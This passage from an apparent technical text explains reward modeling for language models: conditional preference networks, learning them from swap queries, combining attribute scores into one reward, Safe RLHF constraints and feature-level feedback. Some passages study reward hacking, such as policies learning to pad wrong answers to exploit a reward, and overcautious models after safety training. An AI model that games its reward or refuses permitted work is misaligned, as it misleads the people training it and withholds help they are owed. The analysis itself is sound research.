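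Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose someone says that long answers should be warm and short ones brusque, but also that warm answers should be short and brusque ones long. If we start with a long, brusque answer, making it warm is an improvement because it's long. Making it short is then an improvement because it's warm, making it brusque is an improvement because it's short, and making it long is an improvement because it's brusque. These four improvements lead back to the original answer, which would have to be better than itself. No reward function can fit all four statements, though none of them looks wrong on its own.

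Boutilier and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by considering only acyclic nets. They found it hard to think of natural cyclic ones, since a cycle makes all its attributes equally important. Where a cycle seems right, a designer can merge the attributes into one, such as "wine and main course" with four values, though this makes the table larger. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic nets can't capture people's preferences even in some simple domains.

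In the smallest case, two attributes with two values each, there are 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes. Sixteen of them satisfy some acyclic net, and the other eight, including any ranking with the diner's two good dinners on top, need a cyclic one. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a proof that rankings that fit an acyclic net become exponentially rarer as the number of attributes grows. Acyclicity is therefore a substantial assumption about a person, though these results don't show that real preferences are rarely acyclic, because people don't pick their rankings at random.

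### Careless indifference

An acyclic net can still go wrong if people are allowed to say that they don't care. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract example which translates easily. Someone doesn't mind whether an answer is warm or brusque. If it's warm, they prefer it long, and if it's brusque, they prefer it short. This sounds harmless, but the all-else-equal reading produces a loop of four outcomes (∼ means "is exactly as good as"):

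warm, long ≻ warm, short ∼ brusque, short ≻ brusque, long ∼ warm, long

The first and third steps come from the preferences about length, and the second and fourth from the indifference about tone, which must hold for both short and long answers. Together, the steps imply that the warm, long answer is better than itself.

This person probably means that length should match tone, and that neither matching pair is better than the other. A consistent cycle or a merged attribute can express that. Boutilier and colleagues' rule for using indifference safely is that if two values of an attribute are equally good, preferences about its children should be the same under both.

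An annotator who clicks "no preference" may find two tones exactly equal, be unable to decide, or think the answer depends on something the question left out. Recording all of these as indifference may create contradictions the annotator never intended. Leaving the row blank is safer. Alanazi and colleagues allow for such *incomplete* nets, in which a missing row means that the net doesn't compare the two values. In the example, dropping the statement about tone removes the loop and keeps both preferences about length.

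### Learning a net from swap queries

So far the patient has stated which attributes affect which. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that a designer generally doesn't know this in advance, and that many attributes on a long list may be irrelevant. They study how to learn the net by asking questions.

The basic question is a *swap query*, a choice between two outcomes that differ in one attribute, and it is the formal counterpart of a controlled pair. Koriche and Zanuttini cite research showing that people can compare outcomes meaningfully only if they differ on very few attributes. Swap queries are also easier to compute, because a program can look up the answer in a single table. Alanazi and colleagues cite a result that checking whether a given net agrees with a set of choices can be NP-hard when the pairs differ in two attributes.

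Swap queries can find a hidden parent by repeated halving. Suppose someone prefers the longer version of one answer but the shorter version of another, and the two answers differ in eight other attributes. At least one of the eight must affect the preference about length. The person next compares a longer and a shorter version of a new answer, which takes four of those attributes from the first answer and four from the second. Their choice identifies a half of the list that contains a parent. Two more questions narrow that half to one attribute. A list of a thousand attributes would take about ten questions.

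Koriche and Zanuttini combine swap queries with *equivalence queries*, in which the learner presents an entire net and asks whether it's right. If it's wrong, the person supplies a pair that it ranks incorrectly. In practice, a system could use its current net until the person makes a choice that contradicts it. Equivalence queries alone aren't enough, because an unlucky series of counterexamples can rule out very few nets at a time. With swap queries as well, the learner needs at most s + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ swap queries, where n is the number of attributes on the list, e is the number of arrows, and s is the number of rows plus the number of arrows. For the patient's original net, with its three rows and one arrow, this means at most five equivalence queries, plus at most four swap queries if the list has ten attributes, or ten if it has a thousand.

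Alanazi and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could check a whole net, so they use only swap queries. For trees with n two-valued attributes and e arrows, their method needs at most 2n + e log₂ n queries, or about 50 for ten attributes and nine arrows. They also prove that no method using only swap queries can guarantee success with fewer than 2n queries, or 20 in this example.

The number of swap queries needed to learn a net rises steeply with the number of parents. If an attribute may depend on all the others, learning a net can require n·2^(n−1) queries in the worst case. For ten attributes, that is all 5,120 possible swaps. Ruling out a condition can require checking every background, because someone who prefers longer answers in 511 of the 512 possible backgrounds could still prefer a shorter one in the last. So a designer who wants to learn from a manageable number of questions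 has to assume in advance that each preference has few conditions. If that assumption is false, the learned net will be missing conditions.

### Wrong and missing answers

These bounds assume that people always answer, and answer correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider a person who gives no answer, or the wrong one, on some fixed set of pairs. Asking again doesn't help, because the person repeats the same response. Exact learning becomes impossible if the bad responses can cover all the pairs relevant to one row of a table. With ten attributes, that takes 128 bad responses if each attribute has at most two parents, but only one if there is no limit on parents.

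Their remedy is to ask about neighboring pairs and take a majority vote. To check whether the patient prefers a longer answer in a certain background, they change one background feature at a time and ask about length again. With ten attributes there are nine such neighbors. If length has at most one parent, at least eight of the nine have the same correct answer as the original pair. The method is guaranteed to work for trees of this size if no more than two of the nine responses are wrong, or if no more than six are missing. It multiplies the number of questions by up to nine, so 50 questions could become 450.

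The vote works when errors are scattered, but errors in controlled pairs of text may be systematic. If a language model tidies up the spelling whenever it lengthens an answer, all nine neighbors have the same flaw, and if most annotators like clean spelling, the vote will consistently give the wrong answer. Random variation of the kind in the Bradley-Terry model is easier to handle, since a designer can show the same pair to many people. Even then, different people may have different nets, and the majority's answers needn't match any one person's net. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents an algorithm that allows for incoherent preferences and noisy data, and reports tests on synthetic and real datasets.

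### Whether people's choices fit

The mathematics shows what follows if people have preferences of this form, but there is much less evidence on whether they do. Michael and Papageorgiou, in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, describe their work as the first empirical investigation of an algorithm for learning CP-nets reliably and efficiently. But even if an algorithm can recover a CP-net efficiently from suitable data, people's choices may not be suitable data.

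One small experiment tested the all-else-equal reading. Thirty people ranked eight menus and compared 31 pairs of them. The researchers then derived rankings from each person's preferences under four different readings of "I prefer this to that". Two readings fitted best, an optimistic one that in effect compares the best menus of each kind and a pessimistic one that compares the worst. The all-else-equal reading fitted less well. The researchers limited their conclusion to this task, which is very different from judging medical advice. But the result adds to the earlier worry about general statements, since a person who says "I prefer longer answers" may have only the best long answers in mind.

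A designer can test for this by asking about pairs that the net ranks only through a chain of comparisons. If the patient's three statements are right, the patient should choose a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one. If the patient chooses differently, at least one statement is wrong or is missing a condition, or the patient's choices aren't transitive.

### From attributes to text

A CP-net ranks combinations of attribute values, such as "accurate, short, no headings". To apply it to written answers, a designer has to supply a list of attributes and a way to read their values from the text, because the theory doesn't include either.

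The list determines what "all else equal" means. If it leaves out whether an answer makes dangerous suggestions, the earlier answer that suggests skipping blood pressure tablets and a safe one with the same accuracy, length and tone count as the same outcome, and no reasoning from the tables can separate them.

The list can also include combinations that no text could have. For example, an answer can't be very short and also cover every drug interaction, even though each value may be sensible on its own. A chain of improvements that passes through this combination relies on preferences about an answer that the annotator could never have seen.

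Misreading an answer's values is another source of error, and conditional preferences can make it worse. Suppose a model that checks accuracy wrongly marks as accurate a long, confident answer that ibuprofen is fine with blood pressure tablets. The answer belongs at the bottom of the patient's order, but the net places it at the top, as accurate and long. If the checker also passes a short answer with the same mistake, that answer comes second. Among wrong answers that pass the checker, the net therefore ranks long ones higher, although the patient said that wrong answers should be short. A policy trained on this order learns to write long wrong answers, even though every statement in the tables is correct.

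## Turning separate judgments into one reward

Even a program that identifies every attribute correctly can't always rank two answers from all-else-equal judgments. Suppose that, all else equal, a patient prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones, warm to brusque, and short to long. One answer about ibuprofen is accurate but brusque and long, and another is inaccurate but warm and short. The patient's three preferences don't determine which is better. A reward model still has to score both answers, so it needs another source for the trade-off between accuracy, warmth and length.

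### How many pairs stay undecided

The earlier count for ten independent attributes, where the statements ranked only 11% of pairs, extends to any number n of attributes with a better and a worse value each. For answer A to rank above answer B, A must again be at least as good on every attribute. This can happen in three ways for each one: both answers have the better value, both have the worse value, or only A has the better value. That makes 3^n combinations for n attributes, but in 2^n of them the two answers are identical. There are 2^n(2^n − 1)/2 pairs in total, so the statements rank this share of them:

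(3^n − 2^n) / (2^n(2^n − 1)/2)

| Attributes | Pairs ranked | All pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 | 19 | 28 | 68% |
| 5 | 211 | 496 | 43% |
| 10 | 58,025 | 523,776 | 11% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 550 billion | 0.6% |

For large n the share is close to 2 × (3/4)^n, so each new attribute removes about a quarter of it.

These figures assume that all kinds of answer are equally likely, but two answers from the same policy may share most attributes. If they differ in k attributes, and each difference is equally likely to favor either answer, the statements rank them with probability 2^(1−k), which is a half for two differences and an eighth for four. However, improving one attribute often worsens another, as when caveats make an answer more accurate and also longer. Training makes such trade-offs more common, because once it has made every improvement that worsens no attribute,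 any further change makes some attribute worse.

### Two weightings that pick different answers

The simplest reward is a weighted sum, which adds a fixed number of points for each attribute that has its better value. Any positive weights agree with all three of the patient's preferences. Here are two possibilities:

| Weights (accuracy, warmth, shortness) | Accurate, brusque, long | Inaccurate, warm, short |
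|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 3 | 4 |

Both weightings make accuracy the most valuable attribute, but they rank different answers first. With the drift penalty from the earlier example, a one-point lead is enough for one reward to push a policy strongly toward the accurate answer and for the other to push it just as strongly toward the inaccurate one.

### Building a reward from the statements alone

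McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, convert the statements directly into numbers. They use a preference graph like the one for CP-nets, but with the arrows running from better to worse. One of their scores for an outcome is the number of steps in the longest chain of arrows starting at it. These scores agree with every statement because, if A beats B, a chain from A can go to B and then follow B's longest chain, which makes A's score higher.

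For the patient, this score is the number of attributes on which an answer has the better value. The accurate answer gets 1 and the inaccurate one gets 2. Counting this way weights the three attributes equally, though the patient never said they were equally important.

McGeachie and Doyle's example also includes an outcome that no statement mentions. Their longest-chain score gives this outcome 0, the minimum, while another of their scores, which measures down from the top of the graph, gives it 2, the maximum. Both scores are consistent with every statement. During training, a policy may well produce a kind of answer that nobody considered, and the second score would rate it as highly as the best known answers.

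The graph can also become very large. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, avoid building it. They give a weight to every combination of attribute values, such as "accurate", "warm" and "accurate and warm", so that a weighted sum can express any ranking. They then choose the weights w that

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to U(better) ≥ U(worse) + 1 for every statement

where U adds up the weights that apply, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel makes it possible to compute the scores without listing all 3^n − 1 combinations.

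Choosing the smallest weights amounts to assuming in advance that each weight is probably close to zero. This assumption determines the weights where the statements don't. For the patient, the attributes again get equal weight, each contributing 0.5 for its better value and −0.5 for its worse one. The accurate answer therefore scores −0.5 and the inaccurate one 0.5.

The method did fairly well on film ratings from 45 people, misordering about 27% of the pairs that a person had rated differently, compared with 50% for random guessing. When there were many statements, allowing larger combinations of attributes helped, which suggests that the attributes interact. But the researchers derived the statements from the same people's ratings, and some compared films that differed in several ways, such as 1980s thrillers and non-classic horror films. Those statements contain information about trade-offs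 that all-else-equal judgments lack.

### Asking which attribute matters more

A designer can also ask directly about importance. In the TCP-nets of Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, attribute X is more important than attribute Y if, whenever x₁ is better than x₂,

x₁y₁w ≻ x₂y₂w

for all values y₁ and y₂ of Y and every setting w of the other attributes. If the patient says that accuracy is more important than warmth, an accurate, brusque answer beats an inaccurate, warm one of the same length. Importance can also be conditional. Someone might put accuracy first in a question about medicines and warmth first in a message of condolence.

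This definition is very strict, since any improvement in X outweighs any loss in Y. On a five-point scale, a tiny gain in accuracy would justify the lowest score for tone. The statements also compare only two attributes at a time, because Brafman and colleagues doubt that people find larger comparisons natural.

McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, shows that this leaves some pairs undecided. If A is more important than B, and B is more important than C, an outcome that is good only on A still has no ranking against one that is good on both B and C. The patient has the same problem, because accuracy outweighs warmth and shortness individually under both weightings above, but outweighs the two together only under the first.

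### Fixed weights

A designer can simply choose the weights in

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores for each attribute. Rubrics usually combine their criteria in this way. McGeachie calls the main difficulty the "magic number" problem. It's hard to choose a number for each attribute while foreseeing every case in which several minor attributes together outweigh a major one.

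This mistake is easy to make when attributes are correlated. Suppose accuracy is worth two points, while warmth, politeness and empathy are worth one each. If the last three nearly always occur together, a kind tone is worth three points. A kind but wrong answer then scores higher than a curt, correct one, even though accuracy has the largest single weight.

Weights also depend on how much each attribute varies. McGeachie gives the example of someone comparing jobs by salary and time off. If the salaries range only from $44,000 to $45,000, salary should matter much less than if they range from $35,000 to $55,000. *Swing weighting*, a method from decision analysis, bases each attribute's weight on how valuable it would be to move that attribute from its lowest available value to its highest. If a designer rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1 over the answers in a dataset, the weights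 are right only for that dataset's ranges, and the ranges in the policy's answers can change as it trains.

Some training algorithms rescale rewards too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, explains that if the designer adds up several rewards first, the one that varies most can dominate. *GDPO* (2026) proposes to normalize each reward separately before adding them:

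A = Σ w_k (r_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k within the group. Suppose four answers have a 0-or-1 score for accuracy and a style score with a wider range, and both rewards have a weight of 1:

| Accuracy | Style | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
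| 0 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Adding first discourages both accurate answers and encourages both inaccurate ones, while normalizing first gives the highest advantage to the accurate answer with the better style.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) tested separate normalization on image generation, using a preference score that rewards images people like and a checklist that rewards faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse. Combining them with separate normalization improved the preference score by 3.5% and faithfulness by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% improvement in faithfulness from training on faithfulness alone.

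*BalCapRL* (2026) argues mathematically that adding the rewards before computing advantages loses information. Two answers with the same total get the same advantage, even if one is accurate and brusque and the other inaccurate and warm. But if the weights correctly express the trade-offs people would make, answers with equal totals should count equally.

A drawback of normalizing separately is that the trade-off between attributes depends on which answers happen to be in the group. If the four style scores were 5.02, 5.04, 5.06 and 5.08, the last column of the table would be almost the same. A trivial difference in style would count as much as a large one, so the inaccurate answer with the best style would still beat one of the accurate answers.

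### Why additive weights fail for conditional preferences

McGeachie cites the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who argued that weighted sums come extremely close to much more complicated utility functions and are far easier to elicit. Edwards put the correlation between the two above 0.99, provided that more of an attribute is always better or always worse. Conditional preferences can violate this assumption.

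The patient in the CP-net example prefers a long answer if it's accurate and a short one if it's inaccurate. In a weighted sum, the first preference requires a positive weight on length and the second a negative one. A single fitted weight will average the two. Suppose long answers lead by one point when both answers are accurate and trail by one point when both are inaccurate. If both answers are accurate in 80% of the training pairs and inaccurate in the rest, people choose the longer answer 64% of the time, so length gets a weight of 0.57. A policy can then gain points by padding a wrong answer, although people in the data preferred wrong answers to be short.

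Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, solve this by adding numbers to a CP-net. Each attribute has a table f of points, which can depend on the values of its parents:

u = Σ f_i(attribute i, parents of attribute i)

Length can then be worth different amounts in accurate and inaccurate answers. A program can compare two answers just by looking up their points and adding them, whereas a plain CP-net may require a long search.

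The numbers can still contradict the all-else-equal judgments. Suppose an answer gets half a point for being accurate and one point for having the preferred length, which is long if it's accurate and short if it isn't. A short, accurate answer gets 0.5 and a short, inaccurate one gets 1, although the patient prefers accurate answers. To prevent this, improving a parent from x₂ to x₁ must gain at least as many points as its children could lose:

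f_X(x₁) − f_X(x₂) ≥ Σ [f_Y(y, x₂) − f_Y(y, x₁)]

The sum runs over the children Y, and the inequality must hold for all their values y and for every setting of the other parents. This inequality is the numerical version of the priority parents have in a CP-net. In this example, accuracy must be worth at least one point, and more than one to avoid a tie. McGeachie objects that many sets of numbers users might supply would fail this test, and that the failure isn't obvious without calculation.

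### Learning the weights from choices

The designer can instead infer the weights from choices between whole responses, using the logistic regression described earlier. Under the first of the patient's two candidate weightings, 73% of people would choose the accurate answer in the original pair, compared with 27% under the second.

In their work on UCP-nets, Boutilier and colleagues describe how to select useful questions. Replies rule out some weights. For any decision, they calculate the maximum *regret*, which is the most someone could lose by making that decision instead of the best one, given the weights still possible. If the patient's two weightings are the only candidates, either answer risks a regret of one point. A reliable choice between the two answers would reduce this to zero. Asking whether the patient prefers warm answers wouldn't reduce it, because both weightings imply the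 same reply.

Controlled pairs can provide weights too, if many people judge each pair. The pair in the earlier length example identified the right weights this way. But this relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that greater agreement means a larger difference in reward. Suppose 99% of people prefer the answer without a typo in one pair, while only 88% prefer the accurate answer in another because the error is hard to spot. The model then assigns 4.6 points to avoiding the typo and 2 to accuracy, even if everyone who notices the error thinks it's far more serious than the typo.

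Fitting weights to choices between whole responses also brings back the problems of holistic feedback, such as attributes that always vary together and errors that annotators miss.

### Setting a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm instead of choosing how much weight harm gets in the reward. Annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe. A reward model R is trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. C gives more harmful answers higher scores, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labels are needed to place that boundary, because rankings carry information only about differences between scores.

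Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. It is hard to guarantee this for every possible answer, so the researchers limit the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E means the average over prompts and answers, and d controls how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, they use a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, and solve

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d)

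Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the cost is below the limit. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than any of seven fixed weights.

But λ is still a weight, which the designer sets indirectly by choosing d. Under standard assumptions, the policy that is best under the limit would also be best under a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ. Choosing d instead of λ helps if people find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how much helpfulness would make up for it.

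A limit on average cost also lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the policy meets a limit of d = 0 despite the dangerous answer.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a more general version, with one main reward and a minimum for each of the others. A limit can also help prevent over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that finds the point beyond which raising a reward no longer improves true quality, then trains the policy to reach that point and stay there. Finding that point requires a trusted measure of quality, such as the gold reward model in the earlier experiments.

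### Putting one attribute first

Some designers may feel that no amount of warmth can make up for a dangerous error. Under *lexical priority*, the most important attribute decides, and the next one matters only to break a tie. When every attribute has two values, a weighted sum can express this rule if each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the patient's accurate answer beats the inaccurate one by 4 to 3. With ten attributes, doubling the weight at each step makes the top weight 512 times the bottom one.

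The rule works badly with fine-grained scores. If a model rates two answers 3.71 and 3.70 for accuracy, the first wins regardless of its other faults, even if the difference is only noise. Exact ties are rare, so the other attributes hardly ever matter. A designer can create more ties by using a simple label, such as safe or unsafe.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested a rule of this kind. If both answers in a pair were safe, the more helpful one won, and otherwise the less harmful one won. They trained policies on the results with DPO and compared them with Safe RLHF policies, using Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models as judges. A harmlessness score below zero is on the unsafe side:

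| Base model | Safety first: helpful | Safety first: harmless | Safe RLHF: helpful | Safe RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | −0.17 | 0.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | −0.45 | 1.58 | 5.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | −0.47 | −3.69 | 1.69 |

The safety-first rule produced less harmless policies than Safe RLHF on all three base models. One likely reason is that DPO learns only which answer won, so a win for safety counts no more than a win for helpfulness. The two methods also use different training algorithms, which could explain some of the gap. With Safe RLHF, however, helpfulness fell sharply on Mistral, and Liang and colleagues argue that the method can make models too cautious.

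Their own method lets users adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. For each preference, they train one model to follow it and another to do the opposite, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. They add the two resulting differences to a base model, each scaled by a multiplier that users can change. With both multipliers at 1, the combined model was more helpful than Safe RLHF on all three base models, but less harmless on the two Llama models. Which method is better for the Llama models depends on how much harmlessness one would give up for more helpfulness, which the separate scores don't measure.

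## Comparing features and stating reasons

All-else-equal judgments don't show how much each attribute matters, and whole-response comparisons don't show which attribute decided the choice, so a designer can collect both for the same pair. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this on small artificial tasks in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. Their experiments are probably the most direct test so far of all-else-equal judgments as training data for a reward model.

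### Asking about each feature

In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms, then say which one's color they prefer, which one's shape, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum over the features:

R(a) = Σ θ_j R_j(a_j)

Here a_j is mushroom a's value for feature j, R_j scores the possible values of that feature, and θ_j is the feature's weight. The *example loss* is the Bradley-Terry loss for choices between whole mushrooms. The *feature loss* applies the same formula to each R_j separately and adds up the results. Training minimizes

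(1 − β) · example loss + β · feature loss

where β is between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values, and 0.5 consistently worked best.

The earlier ibuprofen example shows what the extra questions add. Every pair had an accurate, long answer and an inaccurate, short one, so three very different sets of weights fitted the choices equally well. Suppose the designer also asks which answer has the better length and which has the better accuracy. People don't care about length, so they split evenly on it, while 88% prefer the first answer's accuracy. With β at 0.5, the average losses are:

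| Points for accuracy and length | Example loss | Feature loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the truth | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 0.37 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| (0, 2) | 0.37 | 1.82 | 1.09 |

The joint loss identifies the truth without any edited pairs, but this depends on annotators judging length without being swayed by accuracy, which people find hard.

The feature loss contains the scores R_j but not the weights θ_j, so the weights are learned entirely from choices between whole items. The questions also assume preferential independence, so they don't work for someone whose preferred length depends on how accurate the response is.

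### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe which features mattered to their choice. They assume any feature a person leaves out was irrelevant, and create new training pairs by swapping its values.

In the paper's example, each item has two features, and a person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ because of the first feature, which might be the amount of poison in a mushroom. Swapping the second feature gives ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩. The algorithm keeps the label, so it records a preference for ⟨0, 2⟩ over ⟨10, 1⟩ that nobody stated. If two items differ in five unmentioned features, one real choice produces 31 synthetic ones.

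The researchers assumed only that the unmentioned features don't matter for this pair and these values. This is more cautious than giving those features any possible value, which would treat them as irrelevant in general.

When the assumption holds, swapping breaks up misleading correlations. If people say they chose the accurate, long answer for its accuracy, the algorithm adds a pair in which an accurate, short answer beats an inaccurate, long one, so length no longer predicts the winner.

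However, people may mention only their main reason. Suppose a patient gives accuracy three points, warmth two and shortness two. They prefer an accurate, warm, short answer to an inaccurate, brusque, long one by 7 points to 0, and explain that the first is accurate. The algorithm creates three more pairs and labels the accurate answer the winner in each:

| Swapped | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | True scores | Synthetic label |
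|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Brusque, short | Warm, long | 5 to 2 | Right |
| Length | Warm, long | Brusque, short | 5 to 2 | Right |
| Both | Brusque, long | Warm, short | 3 to 4 | Wrong |

The patient's all-else-equal preferences don't determine which answer in the last pair is better, and the algorithm picked the wrong one. Across the real pair and the three synthetic ones, warm answers win twice and lose twice, and so do short ones. A reward model fitted to these four pairs would give tone and length no weight, although together they matter more to the patient than accuracy.

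With only two features and an additive reward, the label is correct as long as people name the feature that made the bigger difference. It can be wrong when several unmentioned features add up, or when one feature changes which value of another is better.

### Mushrooms and flights

The mushrooms had six features (texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. Peng and colleagues wrote two reward functions that depended on one feature, two that depended on three, and two that depended on all six, and simulated users who followed them perfectly. They compared four kinds of training data: choices between whole mushrooms, the same choices with feature answers, the same choices with swapping, and all of these together. They measured the probability the trained model gave to the best mushroom, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

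The full method learned an accurate reward from the fewest pairs, and whole-item choices alone did worst. Feature answers and swapping each helped, especially when there were few pairs. The paper shows these results as learning curves without exact figures. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, which makes sense because there are then more irrelevant features to swap.

The test favors the full method in two ways. The simulated users named every relevant feature, so swapping could never produce a wrong label. The curves also measure the amount of data in pairs, even though a pair with six feature questions provides seven answers instead of the one from a plain comparison.

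The second task used descriptions that people had written for an earlier project, saying which flights were best under given reward functions. Each flight had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote that they wanted "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again needed fewer pairs than whole-item choices alone, even though the descriptions were often messy.

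Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online for the mushroom task and assigned 12 to each of three groups. One group compared whole mushrooms, another also answered the feature questions, and the third did both and described the important features. Each person judged 30 pairs. The full method again learned fastest, particularly when few features mattered. But participants applied reward functions that the researchers had taught them to read, rather than their own tastes, so the study can't show whether people know which features drive their choices.

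Participants found feature questions without descriptions significantly harder and more frustrating than whole-item comparisons, and took longer to answer them. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, although it had the most to do. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But with 12 people per group, the difference may be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

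The method also needs a list of features in advance and a reward that is the sum of each feature's contribution. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down this way. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size. They also point out that swapping features may be difficult in text. A program can't exchange the toxicity of two written answers as cleanly as it can exchange the colors of two mushrooms.

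### Feature questions in robotics

Robotics researchers had already asked people for reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred and which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible. They modeled the chance of naming feature f as proportional to

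e^(β θ_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

where Φ_f is the feature's total over a drive, θ_f is its weight, and β measures how reliably people answer. This treats the named feature as probably the largest contributor and doesn't assume that the others are irrelevant. It would therefore interpret the patient's remark about accuracy correctly. Ten people answered 20 questions of each type, with and without the feature question. When they later compared cars trained on their own answers, they chose the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time.

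A pilot study suggested that people also compared drives more reliably when they had to name a feature. The estimated reliability was 5.65, against 1.6 without the feature question. With a one-point difference in reward, people would therefore choose the better drive 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. But the pair-selection algorithm favored drives that differed in only a few features, so the improvement may have come from easier comparisons. In simulations, allowing people to answer "I don't know" to the feature question also improved learning.

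*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fixed list of qualities. Annotators watch two attempts at a task, name the qualities they find relevant, and say which attempt is better on each. For a task that involved putting toast on a plate, 295 pairs produced about 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. Collecting each judgment was about 50% faster than collecting an overall preference, because annotators made several judgments per viewing. At five judgments per pair, each pair would still take two to three times as long as it would with one overall preference.

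On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points. The researchers also ran a simulated comparison in which overall preferences had as many labels as separate judgments. Success rates were then close on one task, at 84% and 79% with overlapping margins of error, but on another the new method's throughput was about 60% higher. More labels may therefore account for some, but not all, of the gain from separate judgments.

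Torne and colleagues train a policy to learn which behavior goes with each combination of quality scores, and the user then requests the scores they want. They don't add the scores into one reward because they think a single sum is more prone to reward hacking. Keeping the scores separate avoids fixing their weights during training, but the user still has to choose sensible targets.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written as sentences. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. Each choice came with the reason that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colors. A reward model trained on choices alone ranked 60% of the new pairs correctly. Adding a version of Peng and colleagues' feature loss, adapted to work without a feature list,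 raised this only to 62%.

Hwang and colleagues' own method splits the model's numerical representation of each movement into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to predict the choice and penalizes any difference in reward between the two movements' remainders, which in effect trains the model to treat all else as equal. The method ranked 82% of the pairs correctly.

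The strict rule did worse when choices had several possible reasons. In two other tasks, each with four or five reasons and a misleading background color, it scored 71% and 76%. A looser rule, which requires only that the stated reason explain more of the difference than everything else, scored 79% and 90%. This fits the swapping example, which showed that an unmentioned feature may still matter. However, programs generated all the reasons in these experiments, so the reasons were probably more reliable than people's explanations would be.

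### Training language models on written reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. The share of correct choices that came with flawed critiques varied by model. It was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, and 44% for a smaller specialized model.

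The researchers therefore add a bonus when the critique resembles one written by a person. Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and counts the matches. *Precision* is the share of the model's arguments that match the person's, and *recall* is the share of the person's arguments that the model found. The two are combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

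A wrong choice earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one with an F1 above 0.5 earns a bonus of up to one more point. If the person identified a fatal error, only that error counts as their argument. Suppose the person rejected an answer because it wrongly said ibuprofen was fine. A critique that mentions this error and the other answer's clearer layout has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it earns a bonus. A critique that mentions only the layout earns no bonus because it misses the fatal error.

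Precision relies on an assumption like the one behind swapping, since a valid argument lowers the model's precision if the person left it out. If an annotator overlooks a factual error because the answer sounds confident, the model gets no credit for pointing out the error in its critique.

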